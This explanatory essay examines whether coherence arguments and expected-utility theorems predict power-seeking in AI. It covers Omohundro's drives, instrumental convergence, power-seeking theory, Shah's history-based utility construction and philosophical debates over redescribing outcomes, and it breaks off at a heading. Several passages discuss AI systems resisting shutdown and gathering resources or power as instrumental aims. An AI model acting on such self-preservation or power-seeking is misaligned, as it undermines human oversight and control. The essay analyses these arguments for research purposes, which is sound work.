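# State-based and history-based utility functions, and whether coherence arguments predict anything

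## Utility functions, histories and the claim that most goals favour power

A utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for things the agent prefers more. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe rational choice. Some AI safety researchers also use them to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that a sufficiently competent system will act as if it maximises some utility function, and that most utility functions give a system reason to stay switched on, gather resources and gain power. If they are right on both counts, a capable system will tend to seek power unless its designers choose its goals with unusual care.

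Critics reply that much depends on what a utility function scores. It may score only the final state of the world, or every step the agent took to get there. If it scores every step, any behaviour maximises some utility function, even random twitching, so calling a system a utility maximiser doesn't help predict what it will do. Judging this triviality objection takes a little decision theory, the two arguments about AI, and an example small enough to write out every possibility.

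### Expected utility

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker wonders whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With the umbrella she stays dry but has to carry it, an outcome with utility 5. Without it she either gets wet (utility 0) or, if the rain holds off, walks dry and unburdened (utility 10). The expected utility of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome o weighted by its probability if she chooses A:

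EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. Her best choice therefore depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order.

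John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in work published in 1944, derived the sizes of utilities from choices between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holidays as prizes, but this example uses fruit. An agent likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries. We offer it either a banana for certain or a lottery that pays an apple with probability p and a cherry otherwise, and vary p until the agent has no preference between them. If that happens at p = 3/4, the banana is three quarters of the way up from cherry to apple, so if we assign 0 to the cherry and 1 to the apple, the banana gets 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

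Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one set of numbers can represent all of an agent's preferences between lotteries, provided that those preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
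- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C, so long as C has the same probability in both gambles and that probability is less than 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

An agent meets all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function over the outcomes. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires Completeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because it is unclear that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

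For what follows, the starting point of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem matters more than any single axiom. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* begins with a set X of outcomes and defines lotteries as probability distributions over X. The preferences, axioms and utility function all refer back to X, and the theorem doesn't limit what X can contain. It could contain pieces of fruit, bank balances, or complete records of everything the agent ever did. Johan Gustafsson is just as permissive in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defines a final outcome as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about".

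### The money pump

According to a coherence argument, an agent's preferences should obey the axioms because an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will do worse, by its own preferences, than it could.

The best-known case concerns Transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. It holds an apple, and a trader offers it a cherry for the apple and one cent. The agent accepts because it prefers cherries to apples by more than a cent's worth. The trader then offers a banana for the cherry and another cent, and the agent accepts again. Finally, the trader offers an apple for the banana and a third cent. The agent now holds the apple it started with and has lost three cents, and the trader can begin again. No utility function could describe this agent, since the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher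 number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple. Gustafsson traces the design to a 1955 paper and retells it with a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each swap between three contracts, until the professor is back with the original contract and $60 poorer.

This simple version of the argument fails against an agent that knows all three offers are coming. The agent can take the cherry and stop, because it can see that taking the banana would lead to the apple and two more lost cents, which it likes less than the cherry it has. Gustafsson accepts this and argues that a convincing money pump has to work on an agent that knows the whole sequence in advance. He builds more elaborate versions that meet this requirement, and claims that they succeed for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence and nearly succeed for Continuity.

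Even a flawless money pump shows only that an agent with circular preferences could lose something. It leaves open whether any real system will have such preferences or get rid of them. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace lists four conditions for a system to get rid of them: it must be able to detect the flaw, the likely losses must be large enough to be worth attention, those losses must move it to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. She concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that its strength is unknown and may be negligible. The money pump also depends on how the outcomes are described. The agent counts as a loser because the description includes only the fruit and money it ends up with. An agent that valued going round in circles would have received something it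 wanted for its money.

### Why many goals might favour the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought that we could predict a good deal about a capable agent that maximises expected utility without knowing its utility function. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example was a chess-playing robot. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire energy and matter, because they help with almost any project.

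Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the plainest example. An agent whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay might place no value on its own existence, but in many circumstances it will count more sand if it survives.

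According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), power has little explicit role in Omohundro's and Bostrom's original papers, and later researchers proposed it as a convergent aim in its own right. Turner, Smith and colleagues developed the first formal theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They worked with reward functions, which score each state of the world as the agent passes through it, and defined power as, roughly, the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and Tadepalli later summarised the finding as showing that, in environments the agent can fully observe, most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays alive and keeps options open. Here "most" refers to a count over the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states.

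An aim can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, but Bostrom moves from usefulness to pursuit in one sentence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Describing the agent with a utility function partly resolves this problem. The function covers everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, so no value is left out that could stop the agent from pursuing what the function favours. But the claim about power then has to be true of whole utility functions, and the agent has to be one that maximises such a function.

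That last requirement is where coherence arguments come in. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk from 2008, went through both arguments in a row. He cited the expected utility theorem, which he took to show that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. His simplest example of such a weakness was somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives round in circles. A system able to rewrite itself, he argued, will want to remove every weakness of this kind. He then derived self-protection and the pursuit of resources. With the later claim about "most" goals added, the combined argument runs:

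1. A capable agent acts as if it maximises the expected utility of some utility function.
2. Most utility functions favour gaining power, in the sense that the acts with the highest expected utility are acts that gain or keep it.
3. So a capable agent will probably seek power, unless somebody has chosen its utility function with care.

The conclusion follows only if "utility function" refers to the same class of functions in both premises, and if the agent's own function can be treated as a random draw from that class. Widening the class makes the premise about capable agents more likely to be true. But AI Impacts points out that with the widest class, the premise excludes no behaviour, since for any course of behaviour there could be a utility function that ranks that course above every other. The premise about power is a claim about most functions in the class, so changing the class can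 change whether it is true.

### The on/off machine

A small machine illustrates the possible classes. It has a screen and runs for T steps. At step 1 the agent chooses "on" or "off", where "off" represents being shut down. If it chooses "off", the screen stays dark to the end; the agent can still press buttons, but they have no effect. If it chooses "on", the screen lights up blank, and at every later step the agent chooses a 0 or a 1, which the screen displays.

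An action is what the agent does at one step, and an observation is what it perceives then, which here is the screen. A state is a snapshot of the world, or of a model of it, at one moment. In this model the state is what the screen shows, though in richer settings an agent may see only part of the state. (Decision theorists often use "state" differently, for facts outside the agent's control, such as whether it rains.) The observation history is the full sequence of the agent's observations. The action-observation history also includes its actions, and "history" on its own will mean this; some writers say "trajectory". A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. For example, a policy that begins with "off" still specifies which digits the agent would have chosen after "on".

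With T = 3 the agent has two choices at each of three steps, which makes eight action sequences:

| Actions | Observation history | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| off, 0, 0 | dark, dark, dark | dark |
| off, 0, 1 | dark, dark, dark | dark |
| off, 1, 0 | dark, dark, dark | dark |
| off, 1, 1 | dark, dark, dark | dark |
| on, 0, 0 | blank, 0, 0 | 0 |
| on, 0, 1 | blank, 0, 1 | 1 |
| on, 1, 0 | blank, 1, 0 | 0 |
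| on, 1, 1 | blank, 1, 1 | 1 |

Because the machine involves no chance, each action sequence produces exactly one action-observation history, so there are also eight action-observation histories. There are only five observation histories, since the four sequences that begin with "off" all look the same on the screen, and only three final states. For a run of length T, there are 2^T action sequences and 1 + 2^(T−1) observation histories, but still only three final states. At T = 10 the numbers are 1,024, 513 and 3.

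The goal domain of a utility function is the set of things to which it assigns values, and each column of the table uses a different one. An agent that wants the screen to show a 1 at the end has a utility function over final states. An agent that wants the screen to show the same digit twice in a row needs a utility function over observation histories, because the last screen alone doesn't show whether it succeeded. An agent that wants to switch the machine off and then press 0 followed by 1 in the dark needs a utility function over action-observation histories, because the screen looks the same whichever digits it presses in the dark.

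All three agents can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, each with its own set of outcomes as X. The axioms do not settle which set is right for a capable AI system, that is, what its utility function may depend on. Both premises of the argument about power require an answer to that question.

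## Why every policy maximises some utility function over histories

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that if utility may depend on the complete action-observation history, every policy, even a pointless one, maximises some utility function. The claim that a capable agent acts as if it maximises expected utility would then predict nothing about its behaviour.

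### Shah's construction

Let π be a deterministic policy, so that π(h) is the one action the agent takes after history h. Shah's function gives a utility to each step of a run:

U(h, a) = 1 if π(h) = a, and 0 otherwise

Here h is everything that happened before the step, and a is the action the agent takes at that step. The utility of a complete history is the sum of the values at each step, which is the number of times the agent did what π prescribes.

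To see that π maximises this function, suppose a run lasts T steps. Each step adds at most 1, so no history has a utility above T. An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, whatever it observes, so its utility is always T and no policy can have a higher expected utility. A policy with any chance of reaching a history where it departs from π has an expected utility below T, so the only policies that tie with π are those that differ from it solely after histories that never occur. The proof makes no assumption about how the environment responds to the agent, so it holds whether or not chance is involved.

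On the on/off machine with T = 3, take the policy "off at step 1, 0 at step 2, 1 at step 3, whatever has happened so far". Shah's recipe gives these utilities:

| Actions | Utility |
|---|---|
| off, 0, 0 | 2 |
| off, 0, 1 | 3 |
| off, 1, 0 | 1 |
| off, 1, 1 | 2 |
| on, 0, 0 | 1 |
| on, 0, 1 | 2 |
| on, 1, 0 | 0 |
| on, 1, 1 | 1 |

This agent does best by shutting the machine down and then pressing two dead buttons in the right order. For a different policy, the 3 would go in a different row. So knowing only that an agent maximises some utility function over histories doesn't let us rule out any row of the table.

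The function also doesn't help predict the agent's next action, because calculating U for that action requires knowing what π prescribes. A commenter on Shah's post had earlier called this the "Texas sharpshooter" utility function, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

### Runs that can end early

The proof relies on every run lasting T steps. Suppose instead that choosing "off" ends the run at once. Let π be the policy that chooses "off" at step 1 but would press 0 at every later step if it had chosen "on". An agent that follows π earns 1 in total. An agent that chooses "on" earns nothing at step 1, but it can then follow π and earn 1 at each remaining step, for a total of 2 when T = 3 and 9 when T = 10. So π does not maximise the utility function built from it.

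A co-author of an earlier paper containing a similar construction pointed this out in a comment on Shah's post. The repair is to keep utility at 0 from the first deviation onwards:

U′(h, a) = 1 if π(h) = a and every action in h also agrees with π, and 0 otherwise

| Behaviour when "off" ends the run | Total under U | Total under U′ |
|---|---|---|
| off | 1 | 1 |
| on, then 0 twice (T = 3) | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
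| on, then 0 nine times (T = 10) | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 |

The repair always works. Any policy that departs from π earns the same as π until the first departure. It earns 0 at that step and every later one, while π earns 1 at that step and can't earn less than 0 later. So π has the higher total, however long either run lasts.

Shah replied that he had been assuming an infinite run, where both versions work. This requires a way to add up infinitely many 1s. The usual way is discounting, which multiplies the utility at each successive step by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. Following π then gives a total utility of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), and any deviation gives less.

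The result doesn't hold in reverse when runs are endless, because some utility functions then have no policy that maximises them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which the agent should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step, so no policy is best. The paper excludes such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference.

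### Earlier versions

Shah said the construction was not new, and that he thought he had seen it in more than one place. Daniel Dewey had proved the same result seven years earlier, in a draft of *Learning what to value* (2011), a paper on how to design highly intelligent agents that act as intended. Dewey compared reward maximisers with observation-utility maximisers. A reward maximiser pursues a reward signal from its environment, and Dewey argued that a powerful one would try to take control of the signal's source. An observation-utility maximiser applies its own utility function to its history of interaction with the world, which includes its actions as well as its observations.

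Dewey proved that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximiser. Observation-utility maximisers therefore share no characteristic behaviour, unlike reward maximisers, for which he had found one. For any agent A, he gives a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one A would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

Dewey's version needs no changes because it scores the whole history at once. If "off" ends the run and A chooses "off", that short history gets 1 and every history that begins with "on" gets 0. His version also doesn't need discounting, since the total never exceeds 1.

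Readers of the draft disagreed about whether the resulting agent really maximises utility. One objected that it runs A, sees what A does, and labels that action "1", so the label plays no part in the choice. Another replied that the agent still takes the action with the highest utility, which is all the definition requires. The reply is correct about the definition, but the objection identifies a limit of the proof, which shows that a utility function fits the agent's behaviour without explaining how the agent arrives at that behaviour. Shah also relies on this distinction. He expects an agent that works by maximising an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that somebody can write into a machine has to be fairly simple.

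The paper that Shah cites for the construction is *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, and it puts the mathematics to a more hopeful use. The paper proposes to train a model on human feedback and then use that model's scores to reward an AI agent. To justify the ambition, it asks whether a suitable reward function exists at all. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends and avoids various known failures. If H is not empty, the paper argues, then some reward function makes every optimal policy stay within H. A trivial example rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. (Strictly, some policy must also be able to stay within H for certain, which bad luck in the environment could prevent.)

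If H contains only the histories in which an agent follows π, this is the same as the repaired construction except for the timing of the rewards. Leike and colleagues welcome the result that any behaviour has a matching reward function, because it means good behaviour has one too. They then ask whether a reward model could represent that function, learn it from a realistic amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases, none of which the existence proof establishes.

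### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem still rules out

If every policy maximises a utility function, it may look as though the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has no content. Whether that follows depends on which of these three claims one has in mind:

- Any finite record of behaviour fits a constant utility function.
- Any deterministic policy is optimal for some non-constant utility function over action-observation histories.
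- An agent's preferences over all lotteries on a fixed set of outcomes can violate the axioms, and then no utility function over those outcomes represents them.

A constant utility function gives every outcome the same number, so any action an agent takes maximises it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, includes indifference between all outcomes among the possible descriptions of a creature that just twitches on the ground. A constant function works for any goal domain, including final states, but it is easy to dismiss because an indifferent agent has no reason to choose one action over another.

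Shah's construction can't be dismissed on those grounds, because it makes the agent's actual behaviour strictly better than any behaviour that could visibly differ from it. But it needs a utility function over a richer domain than final states or observation histories. On the on/off machine, no utility function over either of those could make "off, 0, 1" strictly better than "off, 0, 0", because the screen stays dark in both.

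Lotteries are where the theorem has something to rule out. Suppose that an agent likes the machine to finish showing a 1, likes a 0 less, and likes a dark screen least. We offer it two choices:

| | Option A | Option B | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0 for certain | 1 with probability 80%, otherwise dark | A |
| Second choice | 0 with probability 25%, otherwise dark | 1 with probability 20%, otherwise dark | B |

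Suppose the dark screen has utility 0, the 1 has utility 1, and the 0 has some utility u. The first choice requires u > 0.8. The second requires 0.25u < 0.2, so u < 0.8. No number satisfies both, so no utility function over these three outcomes represents the agent's preferences. The agent violates the Independence axiom because its preference reverses when a 75% chance of a dark screen is mixed into each option of the first choice to produce the second.

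The contradiction would remain if we replaced the final states in this example with three complete histories, such as "on, 0, 1", "on, 0, 0" and "off, 0, 0". So the theorem still rules out some preferences when utility depends on complete histories, provided that the set of outcomes stays fixed and the agent has preferences over all the lotteries on it.

A policy reveals far fewer preferences than that. The machine with T = 3 has eight histories, which make 28 pairs. An agent that chooses "off, 0, 1" shows that it ranks this history above the other seven. Its policy also specifies what it would have done after other beginnings, which adds five more comparisons. For example, the history it would have produced after "on" ranks above the other three that begin with "on". That makes 12 pairs, and these preferences can never form a cycle. The policy doesn't reveal how the agent ranks two histories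 if the agent would choose neither in any situation where both are available.

Shah attributes this to his assumption of a deterministic world, where the axioms require little more than transitive preferences and a single choice of history can't reveal a cycle in them. This is true, but the construction works equally well when the environment involves chance. The more important reason is that a complete history records the actions taken, so two different actions at the same point can never lead to the same complete history. The agent therefore never faces two real options that share an outcome. The independence axiom concerns gambles that do share an outcome, so an agent's actions alone can't show that it has violated it.

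To show that an agent violates expected utility maximisation, we would need to know how it would choose between lotteries it never faces. Shah has accepted that maximising expected utility is not vacuous if we know enough about these hypothetical choices. An observer could still explain away an apparent violation by counting the same outcome as a new one each time it comes up. Philosophers had debated this move long before AI safety researchers took up the argument.

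### Policies that involve chance

The construction assumed that π picks one action after each history. Leike and colleagues define a policy more broadly, as a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action. *Agents and Devices* (2018) uses the same definition.

Suppose an agent turns the machine on and then tosses a fair coin to choose each digit. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of the four histories that begin with "on". That average is lower than the highest of the four utilities unless all four are equal. So tossing the coin is optimal only if the four histories have equal utility, in which case an agent that always pressed 0 would do just as well. The same is true of a biased coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten. A utility function over histories can therefore make a random policy optimal, but never the only optimal policy.

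We can adapt Shah's function by giving a step utility 1 if the agent takes any action that its policy sometimes takes, and 0 otherwise. But if the agent also tosses a coin to choose between "on" and "off", all eight histories must have the same utility, so the function is constant again. This fits a result in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that some optimal policy is always deterministic when utility over histories is continuous.

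We can restore a strict preference by counting the coin tosses as observations. An agent that looks at the coin and presses the matching digit is following a deterministic policy, so Shah's original construction applies to it. Alternatively, we can treat randomness as error. The model in *Agents and Devices* has a parameter for how often the agent departs from its best actions. We can use it to calculate how probable a recorded sequence of actions would be if the agent had a given utility function. Some utility functions then explain the record better than others. The commenter who supplied the repair to Shah's function recommended this approach for distinguishing real agents from things that merely fit the construction.

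### What Shah concludes

Shah was answering the argument that superintelligent agents will be dangerous because they will look to us like maximisers of expected utility, and such maximisers are dangerous. According to this argument, they will look like maximisers because they would notice and fix any incoherence that humans could spot. Shah accepts that they will look like maximisers, but he denies that we can infer anything about danger from this, since everything looks like a maximiser of some utility function. He thinks the danger comes from goal-directed behaviour, a term he leaves to intuition, and from agents built to maximise an explicit reward.

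Shah's examples of behaviour without a goal are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a huge table of randomly generated actions. Each maximises some utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them. One reader objected that a twitching robot might be dangerous, since it would have to gather resources to prevent a breakdown and keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximise its total amount of twitching could be a threat. But his robot is just a set of motors connected to a random number generator, and it isn't trying to twitch. If it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns the highest value to breaking down at exactly that moment.

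Shah argues that such a robot could still be intelligent in principle. It might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no influence on what the robot does. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems, and he was arguing against the idea that we can infer goals from intelligence alone.

The same reasoning weakens a common worry that even a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. If a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and somebody mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, the function is slightly wrong but the result is only a sore toe. The worry makes sense for functions that are wrong about something important, such as whether people care if their experiences are real. But these functions come from a small, special subset of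 utility functions, and nearly all the functions in that subset describe goals.

Shah later made the point another way. If the case for AI risk is sound, it should also hold in a deterministic universe that the AI can predict perfectly. There the AI never has to weigh probabilities, and the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences. Hardly anyone would claim that transitivity alone leads an AI to take over the world, so the case for AI risk must depend on something else.

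A year after his post, Shah wrote that people probably will build goal-directed agents, and that he had meant to show that arguments about AI risk depend on intuitions rather than on theorems. Arguments other than the theorems may give reason to expect goal-directed AI. One is that developers have reason to build it. Another, which Eliezer Yudkowsky made in a 2026 response to Shah's post, is that training would remove arbitrary preferences over histories.

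Later writers have mostly accepted the formal point. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound, but says Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) says that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when applied to histories, and treats this as a known limitation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximising utility, and holds that stronger results require restricting which utility functions are allowed.

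### Kosoy's review

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed in a review of the post that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour. She thought it important to correct anyone who believed they do, but she doubted that Yudkowsky, whose writing on coherence Shah was answering, meant to claim this. As she reads him, coherence arguments start from the assumption that an agent is goal-directed and show that expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model for it.

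Shah replied to this kind of criticism that his post deliberately misses the point of coherence arguments. He said that, whatever Yudkowsky meant, readers come away believing the theorems show that advanced AI will have goals, and he wrote the post to correct that belief. He and Kosoy therefore agree about the mathematics. If Kosoy is right about the purpose of coherence arguments, the first premise of the argument about power should say that a capable agent *with goals* acts as if it maximises expected utility. The argument would then need separate grounds for thinking that capable agents have goals.

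Kosoy and Shah differed over what to do next. She read him as proposing to make AI safe by building systems that are not goal-directed. She was sceptical because she thought the world would probably need powerful goal-directed systems to defend against unaligned ones. Shah replied that he no longer held that view, if he ever had, and that he now thought deep reinforcement learning would likely produce strongly goal-directed systems. Kosoy also conceded that knowing that a goal-directed agent maximises expected utility "doesn't buy us much" without further constraints. She took this as a sign that the assumptions behind the theorems are too weak for studying goal-directed behaviour and that researchers should look for better ones.

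## How finely outcomes may be distinguished in decision theory

Shah's construction uses outcomes so detailed that no two actions lead to the same one. Philosophers of decision theory had already encountered this problem in everyday choices. When someone's choices seem to violate an axiom, a defender of the axiom can split one of the outcomes in two so that the choices obey it.

Splitting one outcome into two is sometimes clearly reasonable. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) retell Amartya Sen's story about a woman who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. When he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away. Tea with a man who serves cocaine is a different prospect from the tea she first accepted, so she has not contradicted herself. But if defenders of the axioms can split outcomes however they like, the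 axioms do not rule out any choices.

### Maurice and the mountains

The best-known example comes from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home instead would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him rather than cowardly. So he prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home, which violates Transitivity.

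Maurice's explanation makes sense, though, and it suggests a split. Let H_R be staying at home having turned down Rome, and H_M staying at home having turned down the mountains. His preferences are then:

H_R > Rome > mountains > H_M

The preferences no longer form a cycle. We can't use the money pump to judge whether the split is fair, because its result depends on whether H_R and H_M are the same outcome.

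Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, applies the same trick to a less sympathetic case. Herb buys shares and wants only a high return, yet he picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are two outcomes, Herb's preferences are also transitive. The trick works on any cycle. Transitivity only constrains choices that share an outcome, and no two choices share one if every outcome's description includes the alternative.

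### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais aimed his example, published in 1953, at the Independence axiom. An urn holds 100 numbered balls, and the amount the agent wins depends on which one comes out. The payoffs are in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: option A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: option B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
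| Second choice: option C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: option D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B and D over C. A guarantees a fortune, and B puts it at risk. With both C and D the agent will probably get nothing, so it may as well try for the larger prize.

No utility function over amounts of money fits these choices. Choosing A over B requires

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) + 0.89 u(100)

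and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). Choosing D over C requires exactly the reverse. The table shows why: A and B pay the same on balls 12–100, and so do C and D. Without that column, the two choices are identical.

The usual rescue adds regret. Somebody who chose B and drew ball 11 threw away a certain fortune, and would feel terrible about it. Somebody who chose D and drew ball 11 would probably have won nothing anyway. So the zero under B becomes "0 with regret". Suppose that 0 has utility 0, 100 has utility 1, 500 has utility 1.2, and "0 with regret" has utility −2. Then:

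| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 0.12 − 0.02 + 0.89 = 0.99 |
| C | 0.11 |
| D | 0.12 |

The agent now maximises expected utility by choosing A and D. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described this reply in 1968 without endorsing it, and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

Baccelli and Mongin object that the rescue adds regret to only one cell of the table. An agent who chose A and drew one of balls 1–10 would also regret missing 500. Theories of regret usually compare, ball by ball, what the agent got with what the other option would have paid. On the utilities above, the greatest possible regret is 0.2 for A and C, and 1 for B and D. An agent who minimizes its greatest regret therefore chooses A and C, rather than the A and D of Allais's example. Other ball-by-ball theories also treat the two choices alike, unless a separate draw settles each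 option.

Disappointment, which compares what the agent got with what the *same* option might have paid, explains the choice of A and D better than regret does. B pays 139 on average and D pays 50, so drawing a zero is more disappointing under B. An agent who averages over the balls can therefore choose A and D, provided that the agent minds a shortfall of 139 far more than one of 50 or less. The utilities in the table above roughly meet this condition. Baccelli and Mongin claim that a very cautious agent, who picks the option with the better worst case, will choose A and D, but their figures don't support this. C's worst result falls only 11 short of its average and D's falls 50 short, so the cautious agent would pick C over D.

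Independence still fails as a claim about money, because how bad a zero is on ball 11 now depends on what the other balls would have paid, and the axiom was supposed to exclude that kind of dependence. It isn't violated only because B and D no longer share an outcome on ball 11, so it doesn't apply to the pair.

### Machina's mother

In a 1989 article, the economist Mark Machina described a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind whether her daughter or her son gets it, but she would rather toss a coin to decide than give it to either of them outright. If the treat going to either child has utility 1, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. As with the coin-tossing agent on the on/off machine, no utility function over who gets the treat makes the toss strictly better.

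Suppose the coin favours the daughter. The son could argue that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. If only the final owner of the treat matters, he is right, and she will never stop tossing. Her natural answer is that he has had his chance. Machina concluded that an agent can violate Independence without contradicting itself over time, because risks it has already faced can still matter to it.

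A defender of expected utility can include the way the treat was allocated in the description of each outcome. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" might have utility 2, and "the daughter gets the treat because her mother chose her" utility 1. The mother then prefers the toss and has no reason to repeat it. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires her to rank every lottery over these outcomes, including one in which the daughter is *certain* to get the treat after a fair toss. That lottery is impossible, because a toss the daughter is certain to win isn't fair. Maurice's case raises the same difficulty. He can never choose between H_R and mountaineering, because staying at home when mountaineering is available means turning it down.

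### Broome's argument

Broome used Maurice against a view of rationality named after David Hume. A moderate Humean holds that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but that a *set* of preferences can be irrational if its members don't fit together. Decision theory suits this view because its axioms concern only how preferences fit together. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out Broome's argument in roughly these steps:

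1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, but they form a cycle.
3. The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two outcomes.
4. If any outcome may be split in this way, Transitivity rules out nothing.
5. To prevent that, we must either limit which outcomes count as different or require people to be indifferent between some of them.
6. A moderate Humean can do neither, because both imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves.
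7. So a moderate Humean must either accept every pattern of choice as rational or stop being a Humean.

Broome gives up Humeanism. He proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and he calls such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, we can leave the outcomes separate and say that rationality requires indifference between them unless there is a justifier. Broome regards the two conditions as essentially the same.

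Under either version, Transitivity rules out some preferences. Suppose there is no justifier for preferring H_R to H_M, so Maurice has to value them equally. His choices rank H_R above Rome, Rome above the mountains and the mountains above H_M, so Transitivity requires him to prefer H_R to H_M. He can't do both, so his preferences are irrational. Herb's preferences are also irrational if a share's return is the only thing that could justify preferring it.

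Broome's principle treats two outcomes as the same only when nothing justifies a preference between them. Mamou takes this to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. Filipović, citing the relevant pages of Broome, says that Maurice does have a justification for preferring one to the other if staying at home really would be cowardly. This fits the principle better than Mamou's reading.

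The drawback is that somebody has to decide what justifies a preference, and the axioms can't help. Filipović, drawing on the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, illustrates this by changing Maurice's reason. Instead of worrying about cowardice, Maurice now knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb any. To decide whether feeling silly justifies the split, we would have to know whether the feeling makes staying at home a worse outcome. But that seems to depend on whether Maurice is right to care about it, which is what we wanted to find out. And if feeling silly is enough, it is hard to see why Herb couldn't justify his choices by saying that he hates buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen.

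Broome ties justifiers to how good an outcome is, so his version of decision theory is partly a theory of goodness. According to a review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez objects that such a theory can't guide action, because people can't use the objective ranking of outcomes when they deliberate.

### Dreier's answer

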